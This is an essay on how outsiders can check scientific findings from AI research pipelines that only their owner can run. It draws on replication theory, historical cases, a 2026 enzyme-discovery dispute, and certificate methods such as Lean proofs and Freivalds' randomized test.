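# Checking scientific claims when only one actor can run the automated experiment

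## What a second laboratory does for a claim, and what is lost without one

One of the main ways scientists check an experimental finding is independent repetition, in which a second group does the work again to see whether it gets the same result. Some findings now come from research pipelines that only one party, the owner, can run, so nobody else can repeat the experiment. A pipeline is the whole automated chain that produces a finding: the AI models, the code, the data, the computing power, any laboratory equipment and the rules for choosing what to report. A checker is anyone outside the owner who tries to establish whether the claim is true, such as a referee, an editor, an outside examiner or a reader about to rely on it. When only the owner can run the pipeline, checkers need a method other than repeating the experiment.

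### Reproduction, replication and peer review

Repeating scientific work can mean two different things, and fields name them in conflicting ways. A committee of the US National Academies proposed common definitions in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). It defined reproduction as getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replication as getting consistent results across studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data. In *Replication Part I*, Laymon and Franklin (2021) extend replication to experiments that use a different apparatus with different theoretical assumptions behind it. That wider sense suits a checker who will never have access to the original equipment. According to *Replicability* (2025), researchers still have not settled the terms or agreed on when to call a replication successful.

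Reproduction is a weaker check than replication because rerunning the same code repeats any mistake in it, and the two results still agree. Replication can expose such a mistake, but its outcome is harder to interpret. The National Academies committee warned that a single replication, whether it fails or succeeds, does not settle whether a claim is true.

Peer reviewers normally work from the manuscript. They judge whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusions follow from the reported results, and whether the authors have missed an obvious alternative explanation. They seldom rerun the code or handle the samples, and they cannot see the attempts that the authors left out.

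The National Academies committee collected figures that illustrate the gap. The *American Journal of Political Science* contracts with a university to rerun the analysis in every article before publication. Of the first 116 articles, the results of 8 were reproduced on the first attempt. The other 108 were not necessarily wrong, because such failures mostly come from missing detail about data, code and workflow, but their referees could not tell whether the results were right. In AI research, a survey of 400 algorithms presented at two leading conferences found that 6 percent of the presenters had shared their code.

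A paper that looks sounder can also pass peer review and then fail to replicate. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published evidence for extrasensory perception in a leading journal, after ordinary peer review. Three independent attempts to replicate it failed. Four journals, including the one that had published Bem's paper, then rejected the replications as unoriginal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*.

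### What an outside repetition is for

Repeating an experiment in a second laboratory can save a true claim that referees would have rejected. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren sent *The Lancet* a paper linking a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, to gastritis and ulcers. According to Warren's account, which the philosopher of science John Norton retells in *Replicability of Experiment* (2015), the editors wanted to publish the paper but could find no reviewer who believed the findings, since the accepted view was that bacteria do badly in stomach acid. Warren and Marshall told a colleague named Skirrow, who had the work repeated in his own laboratory, got similar results and informed the journal. *The Lancet* then printed the paper unaltered.

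Skirrow's repetition could not show that the bacterium caused ulcers. It made it much less likely that the bacterium was a contaminant, or a quirk of one laboratory. The psychologist Stefan Schmidt drew up a general list of such services in *Shall we really do it again?* (2009). He gave replication five functions, and the kind of repeat depends on the function:

- To guard against chance, the second team draws a fresh sample and keeps everything else as close to the original as it can.
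- To guard against artefacts (results that come from a flaw in the set-up, such as a faulty thermometer), it keeps the kind of sample and changes the setting and the measuring instruments.
- To guard against fraud, it does the same as for artefacts.
- To learn whether the finding generalises, it moves to a different population.
- To test the underlying hypothesis, it changes nearly everything except the hypothesis.

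For Laymon and Franklin, the overriding purpose of replication is to find confounding causes, and an exact repeat does this badly because it may reproduce whatever was wrong with the original. No amount of further data of the same kind removes a systematic error, which comes from the apparatus or the method.

Bayes's theorem shows why it matters who repeats an experiment. The odds on a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worked example by Brian Earp and David Trafimow. An admirer of a researcher gives odds of 50 to 1 that the researcher's result is true. Another researcher tries to replicate it and fails. The admirer thinks such a failure is half as probable if the result is true as if it is false,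 so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the odds drop to 25 to 1. If every further failure carried the same weight, the odds would fall below even after six failures in total.

Suppose the owner of a pipeline runs it again and gets the same answer. The rerun is evidence against chance, because it would probably have exposed a fluke. It does not help rule out a fault that produces the same answer every time, because with such a fault the rerun succeeds whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio between the claim and the fault is therefore 1, and the odds do not change. The rerun does not help rule out fraud either, because an owner willing to invent a result can also invent its repetition.

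So an owner working alone can fulfill much of the first of Schmidt's functions but hardly any of the second or third. The table lists what a checker can use in place of a second laboratory and what the checker may still miss.

| What a second laboratory does | What a checker can use instead | What may get past |
|---|---|---|
| Guards against chance | Fresh runs by the owner; a count of all attempts; the run record (the log of plans, code, tool calls, versions, failed attempts and human interventions) | Attempts that the owner did not log |
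| Guards against artefacts | Hidden-answer tests, which outsiders set and whose correct answers the owner does not know; rival teams inside one facility; a rebuilt pipeline, or another route to the result | A fault that every team shares; test questions too unlike the claim |
| Guards against fraud | The underlying records; visits by outside examiners; a certificate (an object such as a machine-checkable proof, which lets others confirm the claim without repeating the work) | Records that the owner has altered or withheld |
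| Tests whether the finding generalises | Hidden-answer tests on new kinds of case | Cases that nobody thought to include |
| Tests the underlying hypothesis | Splitting the claim into parts, and testing by other methods those that outsiders can reach | The parts that only the owner can test |

Certificates are by far the best of these where they exist, but most empirical claims have none. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how it was found, so chance, artefact and fraud no longer matter.

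### Air pumps and testimony

Findings that almost nobody could repeat are as old as experimental science. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke built the first vacuum pump that could visibly suck the air out of a large space. It was expensive and complicated, and his descriptions were probably too thin for anyone to build another from them. Yet the historian Friedrich Steinle, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, found that nobody doubted the results. He thinks this was probably because Guericke performed the experiments before large public audiences.

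Robert Boyle had his own air pump by 1659, but few others could repeat his experiments. Only a handful of pumps existed in Europe during the 1660s, and nobody managed to build one from a written description alone, according to Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's history *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985). Christiaan Huygens did build one, and was soon in dispute with the English experimenters over a result that theirs did not show. Boyle offered two substitutes for repetition. He performed experiments in front of witnesses of good standing and named some of them in print. He also wrote very long reports, with engravings of the apparatus and accounts of failed trials, so that a distant reader could judge the experiments almost as if present. Shapin and Schaffer call this second method virtual witnessing.

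Thomas Hobbes, who thought Robert Boyle's whole experimental programme misguided, complained that Boyle's air pump leaked. Witnesses could see that something happened in the glass vessel, but they couldn't see whether the vessel held no air. Hobbes also complained that the gatherings were closed to the public, so the experimenters in effect picked their own witnesses. A demonstration before guests chosen by the experimenters is weaker evidence than one before a sceptic. Both objections also apply to an automated pipeline.

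Scientists also rely on other people's word when no rare machine is involved. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that they do so throughout science. One of his examples was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. No single author had the skill or the time to do the whole experiment, so each had to accept most of the evidence on the testimony of the others. Hardwig's principle is that someone who has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe a claim also has good reason to believe it, even without the expert's evidence. Anyone who rejects the principle must say that none of the 99 authors was justified in believing the paper's conclusion, which seems absurd. Hardwig concluded that deferring to experts is often more rational than working things out for oneself.

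The argument justifies trust only if the believer has good reasons for thinking the witness competent and honest. Such reasons are fairly easy to find among 99 physicists from several institutions, because they know one another's work and many of them would be glad to catch a mistake before publication. An owner that reports on its own pipeline is a single witness, often with money or reputation at stake. The reader would have to take a second laboratory's word as well, but if the two laboratories agreed, the claim could be false only if two separate groups were wrong, or lying, in the same way.

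### Whether science requires repeatability

On the strictest view, a result that nobody can repeat is not yet science. Karl Popper wrote in 1959 that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". A 2011 special section of the journal *Science* called replication the scientific gold standard, and *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025) still takes for granted that independent verification is a cornerstone of science. Replication matters because a real effect should show up again when someone else looks for it properly, and because a claim that anyone can test does not depend on the authority of whoever made it.

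Norton accepts that replication is usually a good guide, but he denies that any general principle makes it one. With *H. pylori*, replication succeeded and scientists rightly accepted the result. Experiments on the healing power of prayer have also been successfully replicated, but sceptics remain unconvinced because they see no way prayer could heal. In the 1920s Dayton Miller, then president of the American Physical Society, repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had found no sign of the ether, the medium physicists once thought carried light. Miller measured an ether wind of about 10 kilometres per second. Einstein replied that an undiscovered source of error was a more likely explanation, and physicists kept relativity.

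Cold fusion is the most instructive of Norton's cases, because people usually remember it as a plain failure to replicate. After two chemists announced in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench, a panel advising the US Department of Energy listed five experiments that had found excess heat and thirteen that had not. Those results alone would hardly have made scientists abandon so valuable an effect. Nuclear physics counted for more, because fusion on the scale claimed should have released about a billion times more neutrons than the chemists reported.

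According to Norton, an experiment supports a conclusion only if two kinds of background fact hold. The conditions must allow the effect to occur and show itself, and nothing else can be imitating or masking it. Replication tests only the second, so how much a successful or failed replication means depends on what scientists already know about the first.

*Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction* argues against Norton that scientists use replication to decide which background facts to rely on in the first place. This seems right. In the cold fusion case, the nuclear physics that counted against the chemists was trustworthy because so many people had measured deuterium reactions before. Together, the two positions suggest that a pipeline finding loses little when nobody can repeat it if it sits among well-tested facts, because a checker can do much of the work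 by comparing it with those facts. A finding in an area with few such facts loses a great deal, and that is where the pipeline's owner will most want to announce discoveries.

In *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, the philosopher Sabina Leonelli (2018) argues that exact repetition makes sense where researchers control nearly everything, as in software or clinical trials. Archaeologists with a unique find, or biologists with a sample that each test uses up, cannot repeat the work, and their data are valuable partly because the material is rare. Such fields instead vet the people who get access, compare across samples, and bring the research together in places where several researchers can check one another's work. They also look for triangulation, which is agreement between results from quite different methods.

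The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Leonelli quotes, agrees that replication is rare and troublesome but wants scientists to keep it as an aspiration. Leonelli disagrees because she thinks demanding repeatability everywhere pushes researchers to write generic protocols and leave out the local peculiarities that a critic most needs to see. Practice in physics partly supports her view. In *The Replication Problem*, Franklin lists ten strategies experimenters use to argue that a result is correct, and independent confirmation is only one of them. Others include calibrating the apparatus on known phenomena, eliminating other explanations one by one, and blind analysis, in which the analysts fix every choice before they see the result.

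Norton and Leonelli make a good case that science can sometimes do without repetition, but their examples do not show that independent people are unnecessary. In each field Leonelli describes, someone other than the original investigator has access to the material, and the physics that discredited cold fusion came from other laboratories.

### What automation changes

Scientists already depend on tools whose workings they cannot inspect. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* describes a study of this problem in ecology and conservation, led by Ivan Jarić of the University of Paris-Saclay. Some wildlife trackers supply only processed locations, not the raw data. Users of large language models often have little or no access to the training data or the underlying algorithms. The researchers recommend testing such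 tools against open datasets and comparing results across several methods. Ecologists can do both because the tool is the only part of the process closed to them, and they still choose the question, run the study and decide what to publish.

An owner who runs the pipeline alone controls all of the instrument, the data, the analyst and the choice of what to report. In earlier science with scarce equipment, someone else nearly always controlled at least one of these. Boyle's witnesses could have contradicted him afterwards. There is only one Large Hadron Collider, but two rival collaborations found the Higgs boson there with separate detectors, as *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) recounts.

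Losing the independent analyst may matter more than it first appears, because some errors and frauds come to light when human analysts argue with their employers, change jobs or talk to colleagues elsewhere. If a model does the analysis inside the owner's system, outsiders lose this way of finding out.

Control over reporting is an old problem that automation makes larger. In surveys that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tabulates, between 48 and 64 percent of researchers in psychology, ecology and evolution admitted to leaving out outcome measures that were not statistically significant. They worked by hand, so each extra analysis took time. A pipeline can try thousands of analyses overnight, and a reader who sees only the one that worked cannot tell it from a first attempt.

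Automation should make experiments easier to check in one respect, because it can leave a far more detailed record than any laboratory notebook. The biostatistician Roger Peng, quoted by the National Academies committee, observed in 2011 that every computational experiment has, at least in theory, a detailed log of everything the computer did. But a pipeline's owner holds the log and decides how much of it to keep and who may read it.

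## Splitting the claim into parts that outsiders can and cannot check

An announcement of a discovery usually makes several claims at once, and outsiders can check some of them far more easily than others. A checker should therefore begin by writing the claims out separately and asking, for each, what evidence someone other than the owner could get. Nearly all of them belong to one of four kinds:

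- Claims about an object that the owner can hand over, such as a proof, a computer program or a DNA sequence. The checker examines the object itself. A machine-checkable proof is the ideal case.
- Claims about the world that others can measure for themselves. If the owner reports that a certain protein sticks to a certain target, any suitable laboratory can make the protein and test it.
- Claims about private data. A company may report a pattern in its customers' medical records, or state what it did and did not use to train a model. Outsiders can look only if the owner lets them.
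- Claims about the pipeline itself, such as how fast it worked, how often it fails or how much people helped. Most of the evidence sits in the run record, which the owner holds.

A single number can combine facts that outsiders can check with facts they can't. *Claude accelerates protein design*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes having the company's model Claude design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, and compares the results with published hit rates (the share of tested designs that work). Anyone who has a binder's sequence can make it and measure how tightly it holds. But the hit rate also depends on how many of the pipeline's designs failed, which a checker can't learn by testing only the successful binders.

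### The enzyme announcement of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery that includes claims of all these kinds. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene of unknown function, and an array (a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats). The array resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array holds a bank of RNA guides, which lead a protein to matching targets.

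*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that began with a single brief to find undescribed systems built around reverse transcriptases in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions, with one agent planning and running each task and another reviewing it. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. ART came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noted a repeat pattern visible "by eye". The agent counted the copies, checked them against systems already described and searched published papers before reporting the find.

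A reader could conclude from this that the pattern exists, that nobody knew of it, that it does something important, and that the AI found it on its own. The evidence for these four conclusions differs a great deal.

### Whether the pattern exists

The claim about the DNA sequence is the easiest part to check, because anyone who has the sequence can count the repeats with ordinary software. In the technical report by Anthropic staff, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe repeat units of about 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA). The arrays contain between 3 and 21 copies, according to Constantin, and none has the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby.

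Outsiders can check the claim that a phage transcribes its array into RNA. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They also analyzed published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, where these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Another laboratory would have to repeat the tests, but a checker could redo the analysis of the published data without one.

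Anthropic quoted Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, who had read the report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". His opinion is some evidence, but he was commenting on a manuscript, and Anthropic, like Boyle with his air pump, chose which witness to name. Anthropic's critics provide better evidence, because none of them seems to doubt that the pattern is there and some say they had already seen it.

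### Whether anyone knew of it before

Anthropic's claim to novelty was fairly narrow. *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and wrote that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

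Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even the narrow claim in a New York Times story, which The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. His team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" and studied them for four years without publishing. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) gives the fullest comparison of the Times story with Anthropic's documents.

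Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". That can be true while Mestre and Shipman are also right, because researchers can know of a system before anyone publishes on it. Anyone can search the literature to test the claim that ART was unpublished, and one earlier paper would refute it. The claim that nobody knew of ART already looks doubtful. Dated drafts or laboratory notes from Copenhagen could settle it if they describe the features that Anthropic's claim depends on. Mestre's four years refer to the enzymes, but he said only "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago" about the repeats. Even that would put his team ahead of Anthropic, whose research group formed in spring 2026.

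Outsiders cannot check another part of the dispute at all, because it concerns private data. Mestre's team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with Claude in the process. Mestre told the Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic answered that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. An outside examiner with access to the training data could search it for the Copenhagen drafts, or for the word "jumbotron" near a phage gene. Finding either would confirm Mestre's concern, but the examiner would have to search all the data to clear Anthropic.

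The match between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak. The repeats are in the phage DNA, so a large search of this enzyme family might well have found them even if the team's notes were not in the training data. None of the reports that Bot Mutiny compared contains evidence that settles the question.

### Whether it does anything important

Anthropic does not know, or claim to know, what ART does for the phage. As Bot Mutiny noted, its scientists concede in the technical report that they "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active". Amodei wrote that the system's "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear.

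The suggestion that ART matters comes from an analogy. According to Anthropic, only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to do more experiments, but it doesn't reliably predict their results. The sample is small and probably biased, since biologists put more effort into systems that look useful. A system with the same features and a dull function could easily have gone unstudied.

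The comparison with CRISPR angered some biologists. One argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed, according to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026). The harder work is finding out what the enzyme does and then making it do something useful.

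Feng Zhang's laboratory had already gone further with a similar pattern. His team searched protein data by computer and found a group of genes, mostly in phages, with regularly spaced repeats like those of CRISPR. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, the team found more than 20,000 different proteins in this family, called Tas, and worked out that the repeats encode an RNA guide for them. Yoon and colleagues only suggest such a role for ART's RNAs and have not shown that the enzyme works on them.

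The objection is sound, but it concerns how much Anthropic has found and gives no reason to doubt the pattern. It also concerns the part of the announcement where Anthropic's monopoly on its pipeline matters least, because any well-equipped phage laboratory could do the follow-up experiments without 950 agents. It could make the enzyme and test whether it copies RNA into DNA, or delete the array or the partner gene and see how the phage fares. Anthropic still listed the function as unknown when it last modified its page on 28 October 2026, and news outlets don't seem to have reported any later experiment on the enzyme by early December.

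### Whether the AI found it on its own

Autonomy is a claim about the pipeline, and Anthropic's own statements about it differ. Bot Mutiny compared two of them. According to the announcement, the scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work", while Amodei said Claude had found the result "mostly, though not entirely". Yoon and colleagues divide the work into two phases. In the first, the search ran "without human intervention" and ended in written reports for human reviewers. In the later phase, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

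These statements are compatible if "found" refers only to the search. But the announcement's wording excludes any human role in directing the analysis, so someone who read only the announcement would underestimate what people contributed. A checker can discover this without access to the pipeline by comparing the two public documents.

"On its own" describes only the search, because people also contributed before and after it. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, and they note that in bacteria and similar microbes these enzymes often work alongside a partner protein and RNAs encoded next to them. The brief therefore sent the agents to a place where an expert would expect to find something. People then read the 19 reports and decided what to pursue in the laboratory. The agents' part was still not trivial, since biologists normally rely on a trained eye to notice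 an odd repeat in raw DNA.

For that stretch, Yoon and colleagues cite the session transcripts, in which they say Claude recognises the repeats directly from the DNA. They attribute this to particular signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. A checker would need access to the inside of the model to confirm that explanation. Confirming the account of the search would require the full prompt, the complete transcripts and every later instruction from a person, with some assurance that the log was complete. Those records would largely settle how much people guided the search, but not Mestre's worry about training data, because a checker cannot tell from a transcript where a model's guesses come from.

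### When a confirmed part lends credit to the rest

The most common mistake with an announcement like this is to confirm one part and then trust the unconfirmed parts more, and some coverage of ART made it. A New York Times report, quoted in SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026), said the genes produce "enzymes that work in a new way", although nobody had shown that the enzyme works at all. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, used the same pattern to support a headline about rewriting the future of gene editing. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, was careful to say that the function is unknown, but treated it as settled that the AI had worked "mostly on its own".

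This is wrong because the repeats would be in the phage DNA whether an agent or a biologist noticed them first. Their presence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim of autonomy and leaves its odds unchanged. For the claim of importance, the ratio is a little above 1, since a system has to exist before it can matter. A combination of claims also can't be more probable than its least probable member. A checker who is 99 percent sure of the pattern and 10 percent sure that it will prove important can be at most 10 percent sure of both.

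An owner who is right about the parts that others can check has shown some care and honesty, which gives outsiders some reason to trust the parts they can't check. But owners know which parts can be checked and have a strong incentive to be most careful there. A detail that the checker picks without warning is therefore a better test of the owner's general reliability than the headline result.

Adaptyv Bio avoided the mistake when it commented on Anthropic's protein binder results, which used Adaptyv's benchmark targets. It concluded that Claude was at least expert-level at running protein design tools, but it answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could now solve all diseases.

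Doubt can also spread from one part of a claim to another without justification. If Mestre's drafts prove that his team saw the array first, Anthropic will lose its claim to priority, but the repeats will still be there and the enzyme will still need testing.

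## Checking the product when checking is cheaper than producing

Some discoveries come with a certificate, and checking it often takes a tiny fraction of the work that the discovery took. A checker should look for a certificate first.

### Factors and counterexamples

An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and RSA encryption is safe only while such products are hard to factor. Cook reports in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) challenge number, in September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude's help, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). AI agents had adapted open-source factoring software to graphics chips and run it on idle machines.

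Checking the answer takes one multiplication. Each factor of an 896-bit RSA number has about 135 digits, so the schoolbook method needs roughly 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. Fast tests then confirm that both factors are prime. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, printed the larger factor of RSA-260 the day after Lu found it, so anyone can divide RSA-260 by that number and see that there is no remainder.

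Multiplying the factors gives the same result whether Claude found them, Weis found them or someone guessed them, so it can't confirm claims about the pipeline, such as how much of the work the agents did or how many machines they used.

A mathematical counterexample can be just as easy to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Hammersley (2026) recounts in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* The conjecture was about maps that use polynomial formulas to move each point to another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first one,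 and no two points can land on the same spot. Alpöge's map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can confirm in a moment. But the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), which a patient reader can check by hand. It therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture is false. Alpöge posted links that ran these calculations on a public website, and other mathematicians confirmed the result within a day.

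### A random test for large products

Some answers are too big to check in full, but a checker can still test them with random numbers. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1977 how to do this for matrix multiplication. Suppose that an owner hands over three square tables of numbers, A, B and C, each with n rows, and claims that C is the product of A and B. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. Freivalds' test avoids doing so:

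1. The checker tosses a coin n times and writes the results as a column of zeros and ones, r.
2. The checker multiplies B by r, and then A by the result.
3. The checker multiplies C by r and compares the two columns.

If C is right, the columns always agree. Each multiplication of a table by a column takes about n² steps, so one round takes about 3n².

If C is wrong, then the true product minus C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The checker's two columns differ in row i by d times the jth coin toss, plus an amount that depends only on the other tosses. For any values of the other tosses, switching the jth toss from 0 to 1 changes this difference by d, so at most one of the two outcomes can make it zero. A wrong answer therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2. With fresh tosses each time, it passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

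For tables with 10,000 rows, ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion steps, while 20 rounds of the test take about 6 billion. The error probability doesn't depend on how the owner went wrong, so the guarantee covers deliberate fakes as well as honest mistakes.

The test depends on the owner not knowing the tosses in advance. An owner who knew that the jth toss would be 0 could put anything in column j of C, because the test multiplies that column by zero. So the checker must toss the coins after the owner has handed over C.

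### What a proof checker guarantees

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so nobody can confirm them by putting in numbers. The certificate is then a proof, which a computer can check if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. A Lean proof has a precise statement and a chain of steps that leads to it. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules.

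Finding a proof can be far harder than checking it. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a 1956 letter about this from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel remarked that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave all their yes-or-no questions to it. Computer scientists now frame this as the P versus NP question, which is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

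In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, less than four hours apart. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the problem using the determinant and the permanent, two functions of a square matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices both functions have far more terms, one for each way of picking one entry from every row with no two in the same column, but they still differ only in their minus signs. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is no shortcut for computing the permanent, although there is a well-known one for the determinant.

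To make this exact, Valiant considered algebraic circuits, which are calculations that start from variables and constants, use only addition and multiplication, and may reuse any intermediate result. Roughly, VP contains the families of polynomials that these circuits can compute in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n, including the determinant. VNP also allows sums of exponentially many values of a VP polynomial, and it contains the permanent. If VP and VNP were equal, circuits could also compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n.

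Anthropic proved that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c > 0. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives OpenAI's bound, which has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n. According to 新智元, for more than forty years nobody had proved that the permanent needs more than about n² log n steps.

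Anthropic's 70-page paper claiming a proof of VP ≠ VNP lists Claude as its only author. Its Lean version has 324 files and about 73,000 lines, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI's version has about 440,000 lines. A referee could spend a year on either version and still miss a gap, but anyone with Lean can have its kernel check every line.

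Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one in the paper. As 新智元 points out, somebody must still make sure that the formal version hasn't dropped an assumption or changed a definition. That person has to read the final statement and every definition it uses, which are usually a small part of the code, but can skip the proof.

For VP ≠ VNP, a reader should check that the formal definition of a circuit allows intermediate results to be reused. If it doesn't, the theorem is about a weaker kind of calculation, and the proof establishes much less than the title claims. The reader should also check which number systems the theorem covers. Anthropic's title claims the result "over every field", that is, for every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. This includes systems of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 equals 0. Plus and minus are the same there, so the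 permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The title's claim is still consistent, because in characteristic 2 a proof can use a different polynomial from VNP, but a reader should confirm that the formal statement does so.

Having two proofs helps here. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps. A reader can compare the two sets of definitions, which would reveal a translation mistake unless both companies had made it.

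The reader must also check the axioms, the statements a proof assumes. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, and a one-line command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The kernel accepts any axiom the writer adds, even a false one, and anything can be proved from a false axiom. Reservoir, the public index of Lean packages, lists a package that its developer describes as a verified proof of P ≠ NP. The developer advertises "Zero `sorry`", meaning that the code never uses the placeholder that lets a writer skip a step. The developer also mentions adding two axioms and describes both as classical results with published proofs. Complexity theorists still regard P versus NP as open, so a sceptic would check those two axioms first.

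A premise can also be part of the theorem's statement, as an "if" at the beginning, in which case the command does not list it. Reservoir's *P vs NP* (2026) describes a package whose theorem separates P from NP if a statement called R holds. The description states in capital letters that R is unproved.

Even a correct and complete formal proof may settle less than its announcement suggested. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI narrowed its original claim when it published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The official prize problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would resolve it. OpenAI proved C and D, which allow an outside force to push the fluid. It showed that a fluid starting at rest can then develop a singularity, roughly a point where its speed becomes infinite, in a finite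 time. A and B are about a fluid with no outside force, and a person who read only the headline could easily miss that difference. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs, explains that a certificate lets readers trust the proof checker's kernel instead of the model, but a person still has to read the statement and decide whether it is the question that matters.

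### Questioning an owner about data

Findings that come from data rarely have a formal proof. Cryptographers have long studied a looser arrangement, the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Freivalds' test is similar in that a weak checker can catch a stronger party's errors by using a check that party can't predict. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) applies interactive proofs to learning from data.

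In their setting, the prover proposes a rule for labelling examples, such as a rule that sorts patients into ill and healthy. The two sides agree beforehand on a class of candidate rules. Both can draw labelled examples from the same source, and neither knows the true pattern. After an exchange of messages the verifier either accepts a rule or rejects. The protocol works if it meets two conditions, for any small error ε and failure probability δ that the verifier chooses:

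- **Completeness.** If the prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier accepts a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class.
- **Soundness.** Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier accepts a worse rule with probability at most δ.

Under a weaker version of the definition, the accepted rule's error rate can be up to a fixed multiple (for example, twice) of the best error rate, plus ε.

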